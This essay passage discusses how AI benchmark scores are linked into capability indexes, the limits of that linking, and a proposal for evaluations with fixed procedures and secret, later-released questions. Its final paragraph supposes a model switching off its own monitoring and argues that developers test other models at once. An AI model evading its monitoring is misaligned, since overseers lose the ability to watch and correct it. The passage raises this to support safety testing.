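Slopes differ a good deal between tests. A model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, but about 35 on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks. The same gain of 30 percentage points can therefore mean very different amounts of progress on different tests, and the index corrects for this.

Ho and colleagues tested an early version of the index against the length of tasks models could complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. The index accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of task length, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. This is fair evidence that combining tests preserves useful information, though both measures rise over time and would correlate for that reason alone. Epoch has since added those task lengths to the index, so the same check today would be partly circular.

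### What linking cannot repair

The calculation for X, Y and Z works only if both tests measure the same thing. Suppose a fourth model, W, also scores 88% on the old test but gets 73% on the new one. Comparing X and Z through W puts Z level with W, and so 20 points above X instead of 40. Perhaps the new test uses pictures and Y is bad at interpreting them. Fitting all the results together will give a number between 20 and 40, but there is no single correct answer, because the new test requires an ability that the old one did not.

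Ho and colleagues found such patterns in their own data. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on a benchmark for identifying where a photograph was taken, on which Google's models did better than predicted. If developers specialise more, as Krakauer suspects they have begun to, links based on older models will become less reliable for newer ones. The formula would also produce a number for the move from ARC-AGI-2 puzzles to ARC-AGI-3 games, however different they are.

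Linking also doesn't determine which tests to include. Lee reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index. In the same month, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put Fable 5.1 five points ahead on a rival index with different components. The two scales are not comparable, but the models should rank in the same order if both indexes precisely measured one general capability.

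Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. These are sensible criteria, but two people could apply them and choose different benchmarks. How questions are grouped into benchmarks also affects the result, because the method treats each benchmark as a unit. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two would roughly double its weight, even if the questions stayed the same.

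Linking two sets of scores also requires many shared results. Anthropic has its own version of the index, which uses hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. *Epoch AI*, a page of online notes about the organisation, reports that Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's because the two sets of data overlap too little.

### Fixing the procedure

A better plan is to fix the procedure and let the tests change. Before each round, the organisers would publish the rules for admitting tests, the weight of each ability and the date of the next revision. They would keep the questions secret until the round was over and then release them. Developers could prepare for the abilities but not the questions, and neither critics nor companies could change the standard after seeing the results.

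First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, already does much of this. Its third round, in October 2026, used ten new problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages. Five systems each had 24 hours to work without human help, and 30 experts marked the answers without knowing which system had written them. The organisers then published the problems, answers, referees' reports and costs, and announced the next round for early January 2027.

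The best system solved nine problems, and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven. Each figure was two higher than in the previous round, but the problems were all new and may have been easier. With ten problems in each round, a rise from five to seven is less than one standard error. The organisers also began deducting points for wrong answers, to give systems a reason to leave a question blank.

Testers could check whether the new problems differ in difficulty from the old ones by also giving them to the previous round's systems. A stored copy of a model doesn't change between rounds, unlike a person, who remembers the first exam and may have studied before the second. If the old systems also did better on the new problems, the problems were probably easier. This comparison depends on companies keeping old models available.

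Organisers can publish weights without revealing any questions. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* lists the components and weights of its indexes for fields such as law and healthcare, and bases the weights on how often each kind of work occurs in the field. A firm that disagrees with the weights can calculate its own total, and any later change to them would be obvious.

Keeping test questions secret makes errors in them harder to find. About a year and a half after FrontierMath's release, Epoch found errors in 42% of all its problems, and outside mathematicians could not have found most of them because they had never seen the problems. Independent auditors, whom Burnell and colleagues recommend, would catch some mistakes before a round of testing, and publishing the questions afterwards would expose others. The organisers also have to keep the questions from everyone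 whose systems they are testing. Letting one developer pay for a test and see more than half of its hardest problems is hard to defend, even if the scores show no sign of cheating.

A fixed procedure for choosing tests cannot establish which abilities they should cover. Bringsjord and Schimanski's 2003 reply about unseen tests was in effect such a procedure, and it failed because ordinary psychometric standards do not determine which abilities count. A committee would have the same trouble if its only rule were to admit good tests. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes how an editorial board of mathematicians helps to judge the significance of unsolved problems. This is reasonable because mathematicians have some shared sense of what matters in their field, but no profession has comparable standing to judge what matters in intelligence as a whole.

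The organisers have to state the scope and purpose of the tests in the rules, and say who may change either. When the scope or purpose changes, they should run the old and new versions of the tests together for at least one round. If the two versions rank systems differently, or if linking their scores through different models gives different results, the organisers should start a new series of scores instead of extending the old one.

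Revising the tests only on a fixed date is too slow for dangerous abilities. If in March a model unexpectedly finds a way to switch off its monitoring, its developer should test other models for the same behaviour at once rather than wait for the January revision. The developer can publish the result separately and leave that year's score as it is.
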